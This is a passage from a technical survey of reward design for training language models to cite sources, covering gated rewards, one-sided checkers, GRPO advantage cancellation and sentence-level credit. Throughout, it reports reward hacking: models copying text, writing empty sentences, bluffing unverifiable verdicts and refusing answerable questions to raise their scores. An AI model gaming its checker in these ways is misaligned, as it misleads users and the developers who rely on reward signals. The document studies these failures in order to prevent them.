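2. A text-matching rule extracts the cited web addresses, up to a limit of 20 so that the agent can't win by citing everything. The judge decides which facts are supported by what the agent saw on those pages.
3. A graph search keeps only the facts that connect to the final answer through shared names.

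The evidence score is the share of facts that survive. The reward combines it with $C$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not:

$$R = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,C\,S$$

$S$ is the answer's evidence score divided by the highest evidence score in its group. A correct answer with the highest score gets a reward of 1, a correct answer with half that score gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of how good its citations are.

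The table shows how a model with four billion parameters did on four sets of hard search questions, in percent correct.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Reward for the answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| CaRR with the gate | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| CaRR, evidence credit for every answer | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

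Without the gate, the model ended up worse on all four sets than before reinforcement learning because of how GRPO computes advantages. In a group of eight rollouts with no correct answer, for example, four might run out of space and get 0, while the other four give a wrong answer with excellent evidence and get 0.3. The mean and standard deviation would both be 0.15, so the wrong answers with excellent evidence would get an advantage of +1. Zhang, Lv and colleagues report that groups with few correct answers or many overlong ones were common early in training.

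The graph search also matters. Removing it lowered the BrowseComp score from 17.5 to 15.1 because the agent learned to document facts unrelated to its answer. The judge seems reliable, agreeing with a human check on 95.1% of 164 support verdicts, although these came from only ten answers. However, the judge may change, because THUDM's code for *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) calls it over the internet as "deepseek-chat", without a version number.

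*H²R* (2026) made a similar comparison in mathematics, with extra credit for good intermediate steps. Accuracy was 45.65% when only correct solutions could earn the credit, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. These figures are weaker support than they appear, because they match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the whole difference may be three problems.

With a gate on correctness, a model that almost never gets the answer right learns almost nothing about citing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns of this and recommends a gradual gate, which multiplies the credit for good behavior by $f\,\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is the answer's F1 score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A fully correct answer then keeps 73% of the credit and a half-correct one keeps 31%. The practical benefit is that half-right answers score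 higher than wrong ones. The paper gives as one reason that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter for GRPO, which never differentiates the reward.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the gate to individual statements. In their method, Ground-GRPO, a statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5. Correct citations on that statement add another 0.5, and wrong ones subtract 0.5. Citations on other statements have no effect on the reward. An answer in the wrong format gets only a partial score for the formatting tags it did produce.

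### Credit for the answer only if the citations hold

In medicine, a right answer with an invented justification can be dangerous. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, give the example of an agent that recommends the right heart drug but cites a 38% reduction in events when the trial found 14%. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to search medical sources and write a list of cited claims, followed by an answer. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that were uncited or unsupported by their citations nearly doubled, from 16.5% to 31.8%. Their alternative is

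$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

- $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- $r_{\text{faith}}$ comes from an entailment model that compares each claim with its citations. If every claim scores above 0.7, it is the average score. If any claim falls short or has no citation, or if there are no claims, it is −0.5.
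- $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned relevant text.
- $r_{\text{concise}}$ falls from 0 to −1 as the number of searches rises to eight.

A correct answer with four relevant searches and an average claim score of 0.9 gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 1.6. If the score of one of its claims drops to 0.6, the gate closes and the reward falls to −0.1. A wrong answer whose claims are all supported gets 0.6, so it scores higher than a correct answer with a single unsupported claim.

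| Reward | Accuracy | Uncited or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Without the gate or $r_{\text{faith}}$ | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| Without $r_{\text{valid}}$ | 73.4% | 6.5% |
| Without $r_{\text{concise}}$ | 74.9% | 5.8% |

A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the claims for this table, and physicians who rechecked a sample found a similar gap between the full model and the one trained on answers alone. Most of the reduction came from the additive term, which lowered the rate from 28.5% to 12.8%. The gate removed well over half of what remained. The full model also relied more on its evidence. When the researchers swapped its search results for results from other questions, its accuracy fell by 16.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the model trained only on correct answers.

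The limit on searches helps close a loophole in $r_{\text{faith}}$. A claim gets the score of its best citation, so a model could search a lot and attach many passages to each claim, which raises the chance that the entailment model accepts one by accident. If it wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant passages, a claim with eight of them passes 34% of the time. Each extra search lowers the reward by only 0.0125, and removing the limit raised the rate of bad claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%. A cap on citations per claim would target the loophole more directly.

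MedAgent-R1 rewards good evidence even when the answer is wrong, which did a lot of harm in CaRR's ablation. MedAgent-R1 probably avoided this harm because the medical model was already right about 70% of the time when reinforcement learning began. Most groups of sampled answers would have included correct ones that scored higher than the wrong answers with good evidence, whereas CaRR's search questions often produced no correct answers.

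None of these three designs is purely rule-based, and all of them need labels.

| Design | Done by rules | Done by a trained model | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-GRPO | format, matching of answers and refusals | whether citations support a statement | correct answers, whether a question is answerable |
| MedAgent-R1 | reading citation markers, counting searches, matching answers | support for claims, relevance of searches | correct answers |
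| CaRR | extracting addresses, graph search | correctness, names, support for facts | correct answers |

Even MedAgent-R1 adjusts its entailment scores during training. The entailment model's weights stay fixed, but the researchers check its scores every 200 steps and rescale them if they have drifted too far.

### When only a rejection can be trusted

All these rewards treat a pass as evidence of a good citation, though a pass on a mechanical check is rather weak evidence. A citation is bad if its identifier is missing from the search log, but the source may still not support the claim even when the identifier is there.

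Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call such checks one-sided in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They measured how often three kinds of check gave wrong verdicts on answers from a four-billion-parameter model.

| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programs (CodeContests) | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
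| Constraints in logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| A language model looking for errors in mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Their method, NOPO, learns only from rejections:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers and run the check.
2. Count the answers that pass, $c$, but don't reinforce them.
3. Make each rejected answer less likely, with a force proportional to

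$$\frac{c}{G} \cdot 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}\right)$$

The first factor is zero if every answer fails, because none of them is then a better alternative. The second is 1 at the start of training and shrinks once the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply it shrinks. NOPO would neither reinforce nor penalize the Saltmere answer that exactly quotes irrelevant passages, whereas GRPO reinforced that answer under the three mechanical tests.

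Xu and colleagues compared GRPO and NOPO on code, logic and mathematics by whether at least one of 16 attempts was right. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. GRPO was much better on a single attempt. On CodeContests, it scored 37.2%, compared with 26.9% for NOPO and 25.0% for the untrained model. NOPO's weaker single-attempt results are a serious drawback for citations, because someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one answer.

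NOPO has not been tried on citations, and there are two reasons for caution. First, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, suppressing bad answers doesn't determine what replaces them. The replacement could be an answer with no citations, which would pass every lookup. Second, the lookup's rejections must be trustworthy. In Badalova and Mayr's test, slightly more than half of the references that CheckIfExist flagged were good, as were nearly all of those it accepted. A search log suits this approach because it is complete, but a bibliographic database with gaps may not.

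### Paying for "I don't know"

A model should be able to say that it can't find a source, so the reward has to assign a score to that response. The score must be high enough that the model doesn't invent citations instead, but low enough that it keeps looking for sources.

Ground-GRPO handles refusals in a second stage of training. The first stage uses 300 questions that the supplied documents can answer. The second uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Its reward includes up to 1 point for refusing an unanswerable question and 0.5 for attempting an answerable one. A program recognizes refusals by comparing the text with a standard apology. Models trained in both stages scored 6.8% higher on an overall measure of trustworthiness than those trained only in the second, and 12.5% higher than those trained only in the first. The largest gain was in refusing at the right time (15.8%).

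The two-stage training failed badly on one model. The standard version of Llama 3.1 8B answered between 1% and 4% of questions before training and 100% afterwards. The first stage may have caused this, because it never rewards refusing. Once all eight responses in every group are attempts to answer, GRPO has no refusals to reinforce in the second stage.

Chen, Asai and colleagues' zero-tolerance reward has the opposite problem. It gives "I don't know" a 1, the same as a correct answer, because the reply contradicts nothing. After training, their model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, many of which are about obscure subjects. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%. The researchers credit the KL penalty with keeping the model from declining even more.

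Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when a model will give up trying. They study rewards that give $b$ for a verdict the checker can't verify and $r$ for one it can. For instance, a model asked whether a program has a bug can answer "buggy" and prove it with an input that makes the program fail, or answer "correct", which no test can prove. If the program does have a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ only if the proof works, which happens with probability $p$. The checker can't distinguish this bluff from the same verdict on a correct program, so it has to reward both equally. The paper's logic problems, which ask whether a goal follows from given rules, have a similar gap because the checker can't distinguish a bluff from a failed proof of a goal that does follow.

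In a group of $n$ answers with $k$ bluffs, the expected advantages (without dividing by the standard deviation) are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

GRPO therefore favors honest attempts when $pr/b > 1$ and bluffs when $pr/b < 1$. For a citation reward, "I found no source" could act as the bluff. If it earns a reward of 0.5 and a sound citation earns 1, a model that finds a sound source 40% of the time learns to claim that there is none, while one that succeeds 60% of the time learns to keep searching. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, the same comparison favors answering when $\lambda < p/(1-p)$, which is another form of the break-even rule for a bad citation.

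Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on logic problems, code and school mathematics. No run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs that started slightly below 1 recovered, because practice under the checker raises $p$. The race in the title is for the attempts to improve before the bluffs crowd them out. On one logic task, four runs that started at 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards for honest attempts, at the same average rate, every run that started below 1 collapsed into bluffing.

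Rewarding honest attempts very generously creates a different problem. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. The counterpart for citations would be a model that claims to have found a source when none exists. Bottman and Oblomkov instead suggest starting with a generous reward, letting the checker raise the success rate, and then reducing the reward. On a harder logic task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where the same model fell to between 4% and 15% when trained at that ratio from the start.

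To apply the rule, a developer would measure $p$ on the model before training and set the rewards accordingly. The threshold is not exact for standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation moves it, from 1 to about 0.77 on one logic task. The experiments also used small models, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and none involved citations.

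## How the penalty reaches the model

GRPO computes advantages by comparing answers to the same question, so a penalty affects the policy only if some of those answers incur it and others don't. Liu and colleagues analyze this in *HERALD* for one fault, citing a source that was not retrieved.

### How a correct penalty cancels

Suppose the checker subtracts $L$ from the reward of every rollout with the fault. Let $r_i$ be a rollout's reward before the penalty, $f_i$ its flag (1 if it has the fault, 0 if not) and $s$ the share of the group that the checker flags. The penalty lowers the group's mean by $Ls$, so a rollout's distance from the mean becomes

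$$(r_i - L f_i) - (\bar r - L s) = (r_i - \bar r) - L(f_i - s)$$

The last term is all that remains of the penalty. It equals $-L(1-s)$ for a flagged rollout and $+Ls$ for a clean one. Its mean square over the group is

$$L^2\left[s(1-s)^2 + (1-s)s^2\right] = L^2 s(1-s)$$

which is largest when half the group has the fault and zero when all or none of it does. Liu and colleagues used $L = 1.2$ and groups of eight:

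| Flagged rollouts | Effect on each flagged one | Effect on each clean one | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.05 | +0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.60 | +0.60 | 0.36 |
| 7 | −0.15 | +1.05 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0 | none left | 0 |

In the last row, even a penalty of 100 would teach the policy nothing.

In the training run, 18 of 58,368 rollouts incurred the penalty. They belonged to seven of the 7,296 groups, and in two of those seven the penalty cancelled out exactly. The penalty therefore changed advantages in only five groups, too few to show whether training made the fault rarer.

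Liu and colleagues explain the two cancellations by the identity above, but it can't account for both. Two fully flagged groups would contain 16 of the 18 flagged rollouts, leaving only two for the other five groups. Division by the standard deviation may explain the rest. The base reward already subtracted about 0.08 for this fault as part of a general penalty. If one flagged rollout scores 0.08 below seven equal ones, subtracting another 1.2 from it increases the gap and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so its advantage stays the same.

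Cancellation matters little while a fault is rare. If the policy starts to produce the fault more often, more groups will contain both faulty and clean answers, and the penalty will begin to take effect. Cancellation is a worse problem when nearly every rollout has the fault. If each rollout independently has a 99% chance of the fault, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a clean answer.

### Groups with equal scores

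With a pass-or-fail reward and a pass rate of $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, and such a group provides no signal from the reward. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a model on school mathematics. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in 14.5%, so more than two thirds of the groups provided no such signal. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, add that the KL term still acts on these groups and can undo earlier learning.

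The simplest remedy is a larger group. When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size from four to eight, final accuracy rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. They also tried replacing the group's mean with a fixed reference, so that a right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. Accuracy was then 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. A fixed reference would also preserve a citation penalty that every rollout in a group receives. But when all the answers in a group are bad, it makes every answer less likely without indicating a better one, and accuracy with groups of four ranged from 64.6% to 90.1% across random seeds.

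Another remedy is to discard equal-score groups and sample new questions until the batch is full. When *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, added this step as the last in a series of changes, its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%. According to *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the step typically requires sampling three times the batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it also discards the hardest questions, and instead draws more answers to them.

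Resampling is less useful for citations because *DAPO*'s filter checks only whether answers are correct. When the reward has several terms, a group can pass the filter because its answers differ in correctness, even though the citation penalty cancels out. A developer who wants the penalty to affect training would have to filter on the citation flag itself, and would then lose every group in which all the answers share the fault.

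Seeding a group with wrong solutions creates the missing contrast in scores. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected mathematics problems that a model solved in all eight attempts. During training, when all the solutions in a group had the same score, they had the policy write two deliberately wrong ones, keeping the group at eight solutions. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks.

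| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Correct solutions with only the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Three imaginary zero scores added to the statistics | 30.7 | 35.9 |

The altered solutions did worse than no seeding, so contrast alone is evidently not enough. These solutions pair sound reasoning with a bad score, so the update discourages the reasoning too. By analogy, it would be safer to have the policy write a whole answer around a source it never opened than to swap one identifier in a good answer. When every rollout shares a fault, the seed has to be a clean answer, which would get +1.05 from the penalty if the other seven are flagged.

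Agrawal and colleagues instead use a second scorer when the first provides no signal. If every answer fails, a trained model scores each answer's individual steps. Otherwise, only the ordinary reward counts. Average accuracy on six mathematics sets rose from 24.8% under GRPO to 27.8% with this method for a small model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a larger one. A citation reward could use an entailment model in the same way when every answer in a group fails a strict rule.

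### Small differences, large advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation has the opposite problem of turning trivial differences into strong signals. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates the advantages for eight rollouts when seven rewards are equal and one is slightly higher. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the gap. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. Liu and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.004 per unit of length, so an answer one unit shorter than seven otherwise equal ones would get the same advantage as the only correct answer in a group.

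This also weakens the effect of the weights chosen for a combined reward. When the answers in a group differ only in whether they have a citation fault, a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 1.2. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about noise, namely that the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards.

Very easy and very hard questions gain influence as a result. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement on a question with pass rate $p$:

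$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, Dr. GRPO averaged 26.6% with the small model, 1.8 points more than GRPO. Dr. GRPO also changes how the update treats long answers, so the gain may not come from dropping the division. The extra weight can sometimes be useful, since a developer may want training to focus most on questions the model almost never gets right. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses a compromise that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Groups with larger differences in reward then have more influence.

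### Errors that a whole group shares

Random checker errors mostly weaken the training signal. If a checker accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones at random, the difference in average reward between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Gupta and Joshi note that subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant part of the error, here the 0.2 that bad answers receive on average.

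Errors within a group may not be independent, though. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors on answers in the same group. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the eight answers then carry as much information about checker error as

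$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones. Xin cautions that shared difficulty may account for part of the correlation. The calculation also relies on the programs' own verdicts instead of human labels, which makes it hard to separate the checker's mistakes from the model's.

The same pattern is likely with citations, because answers to one question tend to cite the same works. Suppose the index lacks a good local history. If all eight answers cite the book, the checker wrongly rejects it every time, but the penalty cancels out and the model learns nothing false from the group. If only three cite it, those three score lower than answers with worse sources that are in the index, and this can happen whenever the question comes up.

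Correlated errors can be less harmful than independent ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on code in which reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered validation reward by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Xin argues that a vote among several checkers would not help, because the errors are correlated within the group of answers, not the panel of checkers. That seems too strong for citations, since a second index that contains the missing book would remove the error. Xin instead proposes choosing a checker according to the form of the answer. This gave 97.1% accuracy on the 55.6% of answers it covered, but Xin chose and tested the checkers on the same labels. A developer could apply this method to citations by checking journal articles against CrossRef and web pages against stored copies.

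### One score for many sentences

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. So when the additive reward ranks the long Saltmere answer first, the update makes its one invented citation more likely along with the nine sound ones.

The remedy is to score smaller units. Pham and colleagues' method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives each sentence its own advantage and applies it to that sentence's tokens, regardless of the rest of the answer. Huang and colleagues' 2024 experiment with fine-grained rewards is still the best direct evidence for scoring citations in smaller units.

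Searches can receive separate credit too. *STAMP* (2026) gives extra credit to the search step that first found each supporting document the answer cites. This raised scores on three sets of hard search questions by 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points over GRPO, but it needs reference information to decide which documents count as support. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) scores up to three searches per rollout by the evidence they find, so a group of rollouts with only wrong answers can still provide a signal. It excludes the retrieved text from the update because the policy didn't generate it.

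A single score also has less effect on each token of a long answer. Standard GRPO averages over an answer's tokens, so an advantage of −1 amounts to −0.01 per token in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in one of 1,000. *What Broke & Why* warns that rambling can therefore weaken the penalty for a wrong answer. *DAPO* instead gives every token in the batch equal weight, which added only one point on AIME but made training more stable.

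### Running the lookups

All of this assumes the checker returns its results on time. *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 questions per round. If each answer had seven references, as in Goyal's run, a round would need about 57,000 lookups. At CheckIfExist's pace of one every 0.8 seconds, they would take almost 13 hours, a delay that a local index avoids.

For lookups over a network, a sensible routine is:

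1. Collect the references from the whole group and look up each distinct one once, so that the same reference gets the same verdict in every answer.
2. Set a time limit for each lookup, and retry a few times if it runs out.
3. Cache "found" and "not found" along with the version of the index, but never cache a timeout, which would turn a brief outage into a permanent rejection.
4. Mark whatever remains as undecided and leave it out of the update.

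The last step matters because a false penalty usually affects only some of the answers in a group. If 2% of answers run into a timeout, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one such answer. If only one answer in a group times out, and the program counts the timeout as a fabricated source and subtracts 1.2, that answer gets the full −1.05, as if it had cited an invented book.

Counting unverifiable citations as fabricated can be harmless in a survey of model behavior. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* separates the two categories, and merging them across 54,000 generations changed none of its conclusions. But those models were not learning from the verdicts. A model trained on verdicts that merge the categories would learn to avoid sources on slow servers.

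*DAPO* offers some evidence for leaving doubtful cases out of the update. When it excluded answers that hit the length limit instead of penalizing them, the model's AIME score rose from 30% to 36%. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which excluding such answers helped with short limits but not with long ones. The case for excluding failed lookups is stronger, because the policy partly determines how long an answer is but doesn't cause a broken connection.

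An excluded answer can't earn a positive advantage, so the policy gets no direct reward for citing pages that time out. But excluded answers aren't penalized either, so they can become more common as penalized answers become rarer. Developers should therefore track the share of undecided citations for each website and investigate if it rises while the search tool is working normally.

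## How copying, brevity and empty sentences raise the score

Training pushes a model toward the easiest way to earn its reward. When the reward counts supported sentences, the easiest way is often to copy, because a source nearly always supports a sentence taken from it. Pham and colleagues measured this effect by training four open models, with three to nine billion parameters, to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that their checker, MiniCheck, marked as supported.

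MiniCheck is a trained model, so the study isn't direct evidence about rule-based checkers. Most of the argument still applies to them, though, and they create a stronger incentive to copy.

### Three kinds of sentence

Suppose the question is why Saltmere closed its trams, and one passage contains the line from the council's accounts, "Repairs to the trams cost the council £90,000 in 1952." Pham and colleagues sort the sentences of an answer as follows:

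- A copied sentence has at least half its words in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. The plainest case is the line from the accounts, repeated whole.
- An authored sentence is any other sentence, such as "In 1952 the council spent ninety thousand pounds mending its tramcars."
- A vacuous sentence is an authored one that the checker accepts even when it sees only the question. "Saltmere closed its trams" is vacuous because it adds nothing to the question.

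An authored sentence counts as grounded if it isn't vacuous and the passages support it.

Before any training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote for ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, but only 4.2% of the copied ones. This is not a quirk of MiniCheck. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers with human labels, annotators had marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. (A copied sentence can still contain an error, since up to half of its words may be the model's own.)

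### Why copying raises the reward

Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. The checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones. Copied sentences therefore contribute $\rho s_c$ to the reward, and authored sentences contribute $(1-\rho)s_a$. Adding the two and collecting the terms in $\rho$ gives

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

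If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than ones the model writes itself, the reward rises as the model copies more. With support rates of 0.95 for copied sentences and 0.80 for the model's own, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If it copies 70%, it scores 0.905, although one in five of its own sentences still lacks support. GRPO can turn even a gap of 0.045 into a strong signal.

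### What training did to the answers

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. Exact match is the share of short reference answers that occur in the model's text, so it falls when the model leaves out facts needed to answer the question.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
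|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Without penalties, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. They shrank to about one sentence, and 81% contained no authored sentence, up from 15%. Copying can't explain the whole gain. At the support rates from before training, an answer containing only copied sentences would score 0.958 on average, and the trained model reached 0.989. The rest presumably came from brevity, since a model that writes only one sentence can choose the one most likely to be supported.

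Under the same reward, Llama 3.1 8B copied almost nothing and instead learned to write sentences such as "A film was made." Its answers averaged 7.6 words, with a reward of 99.8 and an exact match of 0.5.

The KL penalty stopped the extra copying on Qwen3.5-9B. But refusals more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues argue that no strength of KL penalty would remove the problem. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

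$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. They used $\beta = 0.04$. If the original model finds two answers equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy makes that one $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely as the other. It does so whether the extra reward came from better grounding or from copying. A stronger penalty shrinks the honest gain along with the dishonest one.

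The copy penalty subtracts 0.071 times the share of copied words, which is just enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. The penalty reduced copying, but the model began to refuse most questions. Its refusals typically stated that the passages did not contain the answer. The checker must have accepted many of these as supported, or the reward could not have reached 92%. A refusal that passes gets the full score with no copied words to penalize, so it scores higher than any honest attempt that contains a mistake. Across all four models and five question sets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

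### Short answers under other rewards

Any reward that measures only how much of an answer is correct favors short answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for making models more factual. One of these, FAITH, favors very short answers in two ways. It first trains on the short reference answers in question-answering datasets, and its reward model then accepts a prediction if the reference answer contains it.

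When asked for a biography, the FAITH model typically produced a single word. It averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12 for the untrained model. A developer choosing by precision alone would still have picked it, because its precision was the highest of all the models (37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained one).

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same evasion and tries to stop it with a judge. The judge compared each answer with the original model's and gave a reward only if the new one was more informative, regardless of accuracy. The judge apparently still scored the shorter answers higher, perhaps because the original ones contained so many fabrications.

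### Authored-Sentence Credit

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives a whole answer one advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated how this would have affected sentences in the untrained models' answers. Among the sentences that GRPO would have either reinforced or discouraged, it would have reinforced copied sentences almost as often as grounded ones (72.0% and 75.5%), and vacuous ones 58.8% of the time.

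Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, multiplies three tests for each sentence $y_s$:

$$r_s = \mathbb{1}[c(y_s) < 0.5] \cdot \mathbb{1}[g(y_s, q) < 0.5] \cdot \phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big)$$

- The copy test requires that less than half of the sentence, $c(y_s)$, is copied.
- The vacuity test runs the checker $g$ with only the question $q$, and requires it to reject the sentence.
- The support test runs the checker with the passages $P$. If its estimated probability of support, $p$, is 0.5 or less, the credit is zero. Above that, $\phi(p) = 1 - \ln p / \ln 0.5$, so a probability of 0.75 earns 0.58 and one of 0.99 earns 0.99.

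The program then subtracts the mean credit of all sentences in the group's answers from each sentence's credit and divides the result by the standard deviation of those credits. Suppose a group contains two answers about the trams, and the checker assigns full confidence to every verdict. The passages include the survey's passenger figures but no figures for the buses.

| Sentence | Kind | GRPO | Authored-Sentence Credit |
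|---|---|---|---|
| First answer: Repairs to the trams cost the council £90,000 in 1952. | copied | +1 | −1 |
| Saltmere closed its trams. | vacuous | +1 | −1 |
| Passenger numbers had halved since 1945. | grounded | +1 | +1 |
| Second answer: In 1952 the council spent ninety thousand pounds mending its tramcars. | grounded | −1 | +1 |
| The trams carried half as many people in 1952 as in 1945. | grounded | −1 | +1 |
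| The new buses drew bigger crowds. | unsupported | −1 | −1 |

One answer has full support and the other has two-thirds support, so GRPO reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences in the first and discourages two grounded sentences in the second. Under the new method, a sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever another sentence earns credit.

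The next table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over five question sets, three of which were not used in training. Google's Gemma model judged the errors, and a smaller version of MiniCheck counted the supported sentences. Neither was used in training.

| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
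| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.92% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.92% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.87% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty produced the fewest errors only because the model declined to answer four out of five questions. Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate for every model on every question set, by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. Exact match on ASQA changed by at most one point.

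Each test also seems to matter on its own, although most of the comparisons rest on single runs. When trained without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words, more than before training. When it was trained without the vacuity test, its error rate on ExpertQA, a dataset not used in training, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human annotators found a smaller improvement than Gemma did. For each of 250 questions, they labeled one authored sentence from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B and one from the trained version. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a reduction of a quarter, whereas the error rates Gemma measured for the same model and question set fell by more than a third. The drop in the human labels is statistically significant and doesn't depend on any automatic checker, so it is the best evidence that the method improves grounding. It is less clear whether readers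 would notice. In 75 blind comparisons of whole answers, annotators preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, a difference that chance could explain.

### What a policy could still exploit

The copy test only matches strings, so a light paraphrase can pass it. "Repairs to the trams set the council back £90,000 in 1952" shares no five-word sequence with the accounts, so the test counts all of it as the model's own wording.

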